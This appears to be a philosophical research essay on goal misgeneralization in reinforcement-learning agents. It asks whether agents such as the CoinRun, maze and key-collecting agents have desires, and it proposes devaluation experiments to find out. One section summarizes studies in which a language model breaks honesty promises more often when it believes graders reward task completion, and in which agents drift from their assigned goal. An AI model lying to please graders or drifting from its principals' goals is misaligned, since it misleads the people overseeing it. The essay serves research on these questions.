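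Extra experiments with the dish game come closer, because the experimenters continued ordinary training for up to 1,500 million steps and tested the agents every 100 million. When 1 level in 1,000 was a distinguishing level, where pursuing the proxy (the dish) lost reward, agents that were still going for the dish at 200 million steps gradually stopped. With fewer such levels, even the longest training did not help much.

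Even this result doesn't settle whether the dish had been an end, since people can lose ends too, as a reformed miser stops loving money for its own sake. It does show that nothing in the agent preserved the pursuit against correction. I think it's more accurate to say that the proxy had survived because so little had opposed it.

Two further results favour the view that the agents were responding to features. First, the dish attracted agents much more when the experimenters represented it six times in the input, as they did in the main experiments. When it appeared once, like the cheese, even ordinary training mostly avoided the problem. The rewards were the same in both cases, and the dish led to nothing in either, so the difference must come from how easily the network could pick out the dish. Second, corner-game agents were tested in a single maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions.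 As training improved, they fetched the cheese from more positions, with occasional blind spots. This looks more like a response spreading to new situations than like one end replacing another.

### Following one agent through training

The devaluation test with red keys for red chests and blue keys for blue chests could show a means becoming an end if experimenters repeated it on copies of one agent saved during training. They would teach each copy that the red chests were empty, put the keys back and calculate

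D = (share of blue keys it fetches) − (share of red keys it fetches)

If an agent fetches keys only for the chests, D should be high. If D starts high and later falls to about 0 because the agent fetches red keys as well, its pursuit of keys has stopped depending on the chests. If D is never high, the agent never pursued keys as a means, however useful they were to it.

A later copy might also fetch red keys because it had failed to learn that red chests were empty, particularly if networks learn less readily as training goes on. The experimenters would therefore need a second measure:

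C = (share of blue chests it visits) − (share of red chests it visits)

with all the chests unlocked. They should teach each copy until C reaches the same level, rather than for the same number of steps. The telling result would be a falling D with a constant C, since the agent would then avoid an empty chest when it stood open but still fetch the key to it.

A fall in D would show that the pursuit no longer depended on its original reason. Ruling out a cached value or a habit would still require the later copies to keep learning with useless keys, and with an equally demanding routine for comparison. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) has a suitable design. Its simulated agent first spends between 100 and 2,000 trials learning to press a lever that gives a reward half the time. For the next 750 trials, pressing earns no reward and doing something else earns more than before.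 The measure is how often the agent still presses at the end.

The experimenters could also usefully split the training, continuing some copies of one early agent in levels where every chest is full and others in levels where some chests are visibly empty. If D fell only in the first group, the cause would be that nothing had required those agents to keep track of the chests. If D fell in both groups, practice alone would be the more likely cause.

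### The nearest studies

No published study appears to have done this with a game-playing agent like the CoinRun one. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) follows how policies change during training, in a simplified version of the corner game with no inner walls and varying proportions of moved cheese. But that game has only a mouse and its cheese, with no tool, such as a key, that could be made useless.

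Computer models of animal habits are closer to the design. In *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, a simulated agent learned to leave through the left exit for 40,000, 80,000, 160,000 or 320,000 steps before the experimenters switched its goal to the right exit. Agents trained for the two shorter periods changed their behaviour substantially in the first trials after the switch, and the longer an agent had trained, the more habitual its behaviour was. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* tests its agent after 1 to 40 sessions, and includes a version in which all learning stops before the test, as in a frozen network. The task in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* includes a real means, because pressing the lever earns a reward only if the agent then goes to the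 food magazine.

However, researchers built these models to explain what psychologists had seen in rats. When such a model loses its sensitivity to the outcome with practice, it does what it was built to do, but this is little evidence that a network trained with PPO would do the same. The models are also meant to reproduce habit, which is the alternative that the key experiment would have to rule out.

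The closest match in method is a language-model study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). It compares an early and a late copy of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement-learning run, which was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained each copy further on synthetic documents. Some implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and others implied the reverse. The researchers measured how often the model broke an explicit promise to be honest to complete a coding task. The early copy broke its promise much less often after training on either set of documents. The late copy seemed to lie more when it believed that graders rewarded finishing the task.

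This is the kind of measurement that D requires, since it tests at two points in training whether behaviour depends on beliefs about what is rewarded. If the result holds up, and the study presents it cautiously, the model's honesty became more conditional on reward over the course of training, whereas intrinsification would have made some behaviour less conditional on it.

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) explicitly tests for intrinsification. The agent's overall goal is to minimize emissions, but it first spends a period maximizing profit as an instrumental goal and must then switch back. The longer this period lasted, the further all the models drifted from the original goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted least. After 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens of text, it drifted only slightly, by failing to act.

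Here the model does pursue profit first as a means, and it continues after the purpose is gone. But its weights never change, so any change in its behavior must come from the text in its context, which by then contains a long record of pursuing profit. The model may be continuing that pattern, as Gopher did with its needless questions. A follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), makes this more likely. The more recent models it tests kept to their goal under pressure in a simulated stock-trading task, but often drifted when given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. They did so without ever having pursued the other goal as a means themselves.

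## What theories of desire say about these agents

Whether these agents want anything depends partly on what wanting is, and philosophers disagree about that. In *The Nature of Desire*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) distinguish two classical views. On the motivational view, which most philosophers since Hume have taken for granted, to desire something is to be moved to bring it about. On the evaluative view, to desire something is to see it as good in some way.

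Motivation and evaluation usually go together in people, but they conflicted in the CoinRun agent when experimenters let it run through the end wall. The policy kept moving the agent right, although the value estimator had given its highest estimate just before the wall. If desire is motivation, the agent wanted to go right, but if desire is evaluation, and the value estimate counts as an evaluation, it wanted to be at the wall even as it moved away.

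The table lists the verdict each main theory seems to support. Most of these theories are about people and animals, so the verdicts come from applying their definitions to cases they were not written for.

| Theory | To desire something is to… | CoinRun agent | Maze agent | Key collector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-based, simple | be disposed to bring it about | Wants to go right | Wants the corner and often the cheese | Wants keys |
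| Action-based, with belief | be disposed to do what one believes will bring it about | Probably wants nothing | May want the corner or the cheese | May want keys |
| Function-based | have a state whose job is to bring it about | The coin, if anything | The cheese, if anything | Open chests, if anything |
| Learning-based | use representations of it to drive reward learning | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
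| Expected-reward | have a reward system that expects it to be rewarding | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Pleasure-based | be disposed to take pleasure in it | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Interpretationist | behave in a way that the desire makes best sense of | Going right | Both corner and cheese | Keys |

### Acting to bring something about

All three agents pass the simple action-based test, but so do people who seem to lack the relevant desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory implies that a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) discusses a similar case from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which "Radioman" turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for it, so he seems to have the disposition without the desire. The CoinRun agent, which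 runs right on every level, is a lot like Radioman.

Michael Smith's version of the theory adds a role for belief. To want a mango is to be disposed to do whatever you believe is likely to get you one, such as going to the fridge or asking a friend. This is close to what Liljeholm describes as the usual philosophical account of agency, in which desires and beliefs about means together give reasons for acting. To pass Smith's test, the mouse would have to get around unfamiliar walls because of a belief about where the passages lead.

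There is some reason to think that the maze network's information about passages functions like a belief. A belief can normally serve more than one desire. Someone who knows where the tram stop is can use this knowledge to catch a tram, meet a friend there or avoid the ticket inspector. When experimenters changed one activation in the network, the mouse often found its way to other parts of the maze, so the information about passages is useful for more than reaching the corner.

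But beliefs also change when acting on them fails. Suppose experimenters drew an opening on the screen where the maze had a solid wall. A person who had walked into the wall twice would try another way. The frozen mouse has no memory, so after each bump it would see the same picture and be just as likely to walk into the wall again. At most, it has beliefs about what is on the screen at that moment, and it passes Smith's test if those beliefs are enough.

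The CoinRun agent does worse because it never needed to predict what its actions would lead to. Its levels always ran to the right, so it could have completed them with only a tendency to go right and jump at obstacles.

Smith's definition doesn't settle whether the key collector wants keys as a means or as an end. An agent that wants keys for their own sake is disposed to get them, and so is an agent that wants open chests and believes that every key will open one. Only something like a devaluation test could distinguish the two agents.

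Action-based theories also have trouble with the strength of a desire, which they usually equate with its power over action. Cheese attracts the mouse less when the cheese is far from the corner, so on these theories the mouse wants it less there. The encyclopedia describes a similar problem with people: someone who is tired may do less for a child without caring less about the child. Perhaps the mouse wants all cheese equally, and the desire has less influence in unfamiliar places. With a person, we could look for other signs of caring, such as worry, but with the mouse we have only its movements and activations.

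### What the state is for

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau hold that a desire has the function of producing certain actions, whether or not it succeeds. This avoids an objection to Smith's version. A tennis player may believe that a certain way of serving will make him double-fault, and become so nervous that he serves that way. He does not want to double-fault, and causing the fault is not the belief's function.

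A heart gets its function from natural selection. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, follows other philosophers in arguing that learning from feedback can also give something a function. On this view, if training kept a feature of a network because of its effects, the feature's function is to produce those effects.

The CoinRun agent's tendency to go right took it to both the end wall and the coin, but only the coin triggered the reward. Training would still have strengthened the tendency if the designers had removed the walls, but not if they had removed the coins. The tendency's function is therefore to get the coin, and it fails to perform that function when the agent runs past a coin. On this theory, if the agent wants anything, it wants the coin, contrary to the usual description.

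Collecting keys is still for opening chests when the chests have run out, just as a tin opener is still for opening tins in a house without any. One could reply that the key collector's tendency has two functions, to get keys and thereby to open chests, just as a heart pumps blood and thereby delivers oxygen. The mouse's tendency would likewise have the functions of reaching the corner and thereby getting the cheese. But in each case the second function explains why there is a first.

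On this theory, keys would become an end only if training preserved the tendency because it produced keys, regardless of what happened afterwards. The tendency persists in the frozen agent only because nobody changes the weights. As Butlin notes, a thing can persist because of its effects without having those effects as its function. For example, a leak in a gas hose may last because the gas poisons everyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning them is not the leak's function.

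### Learning from reward

Timothy Schroeder, developing an idea of Fred Dretske's, holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. In a later version, quoted by Pober, he and Nomy Arpaly say that to desire something intrinsically is "to constitute" it "as a reward". A reward here is anything that triggers this kind of learning, whether or not it feels good.

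In CoinRun, touching the coin triggered the learning, but the game's code detected the contact and sent the reward to the training program regardless of what the network perceived. The reward would have been the same if the network had mistaken the coin for a buzzsaw. An animal's reward system, however, works from the animal's own perceptions. On a strict reading, therefore, the network wanted nothing even during training. On a more generous reading, the network, the game and the training program together wanted the coin, but nothing wanted to reach the end of the level on either reading.

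Even the generous reading fails once the agent is frozen, because nothing in the running program turns an event into a learning signal. A defender might object that people under anaesthetic still want things while learning nothing. Schroeder's answer is that a lasting desire is a way of being organized. If a representation of the desired thing occurred, it would contribute to a learning signal. Pober compares this to a light bulb that is off but would come on if someone pressed the switch. The frozen agent is not organized this way. Experimenters could restart training, but the reward would then be whatever they chose.

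On this theory, a means also could not have become an end during training. When a child comes to want its mother's presence for its own sake, her presence starts to drive the child's learning, as food does. PPO, by contrast, never adds keys to the reward function, however many the agent collects.

This is a strong conclusion to base on a disputed theory. According to the encyclopedia, learning-based theories are initially the least plausible of those it considers, because they allow a creature that can neither move nor feel to have desires. The frozen agent, by contrast, moves with apparent purpose but cannot learn. If a woman lost all ability to learn from reward and still went to the kitchen to make tea, most people would say she wanted tea.

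Separating learning from acting so sharply is also a choice researchers make. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticize their field for treating learning as finding the solution to a task rather than as adaptation. The objection about freezing would not apply to an agent that kept adapting, although its reward would still come from outside.

### Expecting a reward

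The reward system tracks both the reward it is receiving and the reward it expects next. Arpaly and Schroeder tie desire to the reward being received, but Pober thinks that to desire something is for one's reward system to expect it to be rewarding. In Pober's counterexample to their theory, Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child, buys one years later. His mouth waters as he unwraps it, but it turns out to be far too sweet. Since eating it was not rewarding, Arpaly and Schroeder's theory implies that he had not wanted it. Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer wanted it very much and was disappointed.

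Pober also argues that a desire has to move someone to act before they get what they want, whereas the response to receiving a reward comes only afterwards.

The two theories disagree about addiction. Addicts' reward systems consistently predict more reward from the drug than it brings. Arpaly and Schroeder count this as a mistaken prediction and not a desire, whereas Pober holds that the prediction is the desire. The CoinRun agent's value estimator makes a similar mistake when it predicts a high reward at the end of a level where the coin is elsewhere. On Pober's theory, that prediction could be a desire to reach the end of the level.

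However, Pober thinks something can raise our expectations without our wanting it. In an experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, monkeys got apple juice for pressing the correct lever when a light blinked. At first their dopamine neurons responded to the juice, and after practice they responded to the light. Pober takes this as a sign that the monkeys wanted the juice and the light only predicted it. The end of a level may likewise be a cue for the coin, but if so, a coin in plain view elsewhere should change the estimate, and it made no discernible difference. Pober also requires a link in the brain between the cue and the thing wanted, and nobody has shown that the CoinRun network has such a link.

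More seriously, Pober's argument from timing assumes that the same state expects the reward and produces the action. In a PPO agent, the value estimator predicts reward and the policy produces the action, so neither fits the theory on its own.

An agent that chooses its moves by their estimated values would be a better test. Butlin describes one, DQN, which learned to play Atari games by estimating how much reward would follow each action and taking the action with the highest estimate. If a DQN agent learned to go to the empty corner, the same estimates would both predict reward there and cause the agent to go there. Pober's theory would then give good grounds for saying that the agent wants the corner, even though the estimates would be cached values that further learning could correct. The cached-value reading would therefore be compatible with the reading that credits the agent with a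 desire.

Arpaly and Schroeder object that predictions are true or false while desires are neither. It sounds odd to call the agent's desire for the corner false. Pober replies that desires involve representations of what we want, so they may well represent something about the world. For an agent like DQN, the dispute is partly about whether to call a number a prediction or a desire when it functions as both.

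Pleasure-based theories are hard to apply to these agents. Carolyn Morillo identifies pleasure with the release of dopamine by the brain's reward system, and the nearest thing in PPO is a positive prediction error, which the frozen agent doesn't compute. Her theory is also doubtful because rats without a working reward system still seem to enjoy tastes, which suggests that the dopamine signal isn't the pleasure. Galen Strawson's version requires consciousness, and these experiments give no evidence of it.

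### Making sense of behaviour

Interpretationists attribute desires to an agent based on its behaviour, not on a particular state inside it. In Donald Davidson's version, they interpret that behaviour as a whole, under rules such as treating the agent as consistent in its choice of means. Daniel Dennett puts more weight on prediction. He holds that having a desire is mostly a matter of behaving in ways that can be reliably predicted by attributing that desire.

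Some computer scientists already work this way. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) proposes desires for agents in a cooking game, such as wanting to start cooking, and specifies what would fulfil each one. It then measures how often the agents are likely to fulfil them and how often they do. In one kitchen, an agent trained with PPO never fulfilled the desire to serve but quite often fulfilled the others. The key collector would do well on a desire to pick up keys whether it wanted them as an end or only as a means, so this method cannot detect a means that has become an end.

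The mouse trained with cheese in the 5×5 region took the cheese in most mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, so a desire for the corner alone predicts its behavior poorly. An interpreter does better to attribute both desires and let their strength depend on where the cheese is. People's preferences are changeable too, so this variation need not rule out a real preference. The encyclopedia describes a classic experiment in which people chose one of two bets and were then often willing to pay more for the other. Some philosophers and psychologists conclude that people may have no preference between the two that is independent of how someone asks.

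### Agents with a history

Butlin starts with the more basic question of whether trained systems are agents. On Dretske's account, a bird that learns to eat red pellets is acting, because an internal state causes the pecking and came to do so because it correlates with red pellets. AlexNet, a network that labels pictures, passes the same test, since training made internal states that correlate with pictures of pandas produce the label "panda". But Butlin thinks AlexNet is clearly not an agent.

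He therefore requires learning to be sensitive to instrumental value. The learning process must take account of how the system's outputs affect what the system encounters next, and it must promote success over a whole episode. The label AlexNet gives one picture has no effect on which picture it sees next, whereas the CoinRun agent's jumps earned credit for making a later reward possible.

Butlin says that frozen systems are still agents, because their outputs still result from learning of the right kind. A second network trained to copy such a system's moves from examples would not be an agent, and so would not be acting, even if it played identically and ran past the same coin.

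Butlin's account also gives agents goals, but not the ones attributed to them in the literature on goal misgeneralization. He holds that a system has a goal when we can explain its outputs by how they tend to contribute to greater reward. In CoinRun only the coin brought reward, so an agent that runs to the end of the level without it has failed to achieve its goal. Abel and colleagues would be wary of defining every goal in terms of reward, which is one of the assumptions they call dogmas. Butlin warns that he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act from a goal rather than from habit, so we can't use his account to decide whether the key collector is acting from habit.

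Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems that use a model of their surroundings to search ahead can act for reasons, which is a more demanding kind of agency. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) requires something similar of any agent, the ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. The Sokoban networks, which form and revise plans, are better candidates for having this ability than the CoinRun agent.

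A means can become an end only for an agent that once used it as a means. In Butlin's minimal kind of agency, training depends on what keys lead to, but the agent itself need not take that into account.

### The case for deflation

The deflationary reading can start from Langosco and colleagues' observation that proxy pursuit resembles the errors of image classifiers that rely on shortcuts, meaning features that work in training and fail elsewhere. If a classifier recognizes cows by the grass around them, nobody explains its mistakes by saying that it wants grass. The CoinRun network also turns a picture into probabilities, and it is hard to see why explaining its behavior should require a desire just because the probabilities are for moves rather than labels.

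The best argument for this reading is that the goals people attribute to these agents often predict the wrong behavior. An agent that wanted keys would have no reason to chase the ones it already had, and one that wanted to be at the end wall would have stopped there. Someone who attributes desires to the agents can always explain such a result by adding a mistaken belief or a second desire, but an explanation added only after the result is no evidence that the agent wanted anything.

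The best reply is that knowing the mouse's target helps predict its moves in a new maze, while a list of its responses to the mazes it had seen would not. Even a five-by-five maze without loops can have 557,568,000 layouts, and with 25 places for the mouse to stand, that makes almost 14 billion situations. Someone who knows that the mouse is heading for the top right can look at a new maze and work out most of its route, including the stretches that lead left or down, because they are on the way to the target.

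A deflationist can reply that the network may have learned a general procedure for following open passages to the top right, rather than a list, just as a classifier learns a general procedure for recognizing textures. This is probably true, but a deflationist who accepts it can no longer claim that attributing a goal to the network doesn't help predict its behavior. If the procedure produces a route to the same place in any layout, we need to know the place to predict the route.

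The deflationist can still deny that having a target amounts to having a desire. A heat-seeking missile also reaches its target by routes that nobody planned, and few people think it wants to get there. The disagreement about the mouse seems best framed as one about whether having a target is enough for having a desire. Deflation has the better case for the CoinRun agent, because "go right and jump over things" predicts about as much as any goal. The key collector falls somewhere in between, since naming a key as its target at least helps to predict its route.

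### Wanting the corner or wanting the cheese

Suppose we grant that the mouse has desires. It might want the corner, or it might want the cheese and believe that the cheese is in the corner. To see why these are hard to separate, suppose that it goes to whichever square x has the highest value of

W(x) = u × P(x) + c × K(x)

where P(x) is how probable the mouse thinks it is that the cheese is at x, u is how much it wants cheese, c is how much it wants to be in the corner, and K(x) is 1 for the corner and 0 for every other square. One mouse wants only the corner, so u = 0 and c = 1. Another wants only cheese, so u = 1 and c = 0, but is certain that the cheese is in the corner. For both mice, W is 1 in the corner and 0 everywhere else, so they always go to the same place.

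Langosco and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on inferring rewards from behaviour. Sometimes two descriptions of an agent's goal agree in every situation observed so far but predict different behaviour in another, so we can decide between them with more observations. In other cases the descriptions differ only in how we write them, as when we double every reward, and no observation could reveal the difference. The two mice seem to be a case of the first kind, because the second mouse should change its mind about where the cheese is if the cheese is visible somewhere else.

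But suppose the second mouse never changes its mind, whatever it sees. A frozen network without memory is a fixed rule that turns pictures into probabilities of moves, and the two mice would then follow the same rule. For an interpretationist, there may be no fact about which mouse we have. They could avoid this conclusion by saying that a belief no evidence can change is not a belief, which would make the desire for the corner the better interpretation.

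Other theories can hold that there is a fact about what the agent wants. For a functionalist such as David Lewis, a desire is an internal state with certain typical causes and effects, so the two mice could differ internally even if they always moved alike. On function-based theories, the desire would be for the cheese because of the training history. The indeterminacy therefore depends on interpretationism as well as on the agent's behaviour.

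Several tests could distinguish between the two descriptions. One of them, moving the cheese, has already provided evidence against the second description in some mazes, where the mouse still went to the corner even though the network registered the cheese's new position.

A devaluation test would change u but not P. Experimenters could always put one food in the top right corner of green mazes and another in the bottom right corner of red mazes. They would then train the mouse in open rooms to avoid the first food, and return the mouse to the mazes with no food in sight. If it had been going to the top right corner for the food, it should stop going there but still go to the bottom right corner in red mazes. If it kept going to both corners, it would not be going to the top right for the food, though it might be going there from habit.

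Experimenters could run another test on an agent with memory. A mouse that wanted cheese should look elsewhere after finding the corner empty, while one that wanted the corner should stay or come back. Both might stay if training had never rewarded searching, so the experimenters would first have to teach the mouse to search for food in other mazes.

Inspecting the network could also help, but it would be easier with a different design. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* explains that some agents' code separates a model of the world from an estimate of value, so researchers can at least locate each. They could change where such an agent expects the cheese to be without changing how much it values cheese. In a network like the mouse's, planning may or may not arise, and nobody has programmed beliefs and values as separate parts, which is why redirecting the mouse ruled out neither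 description.
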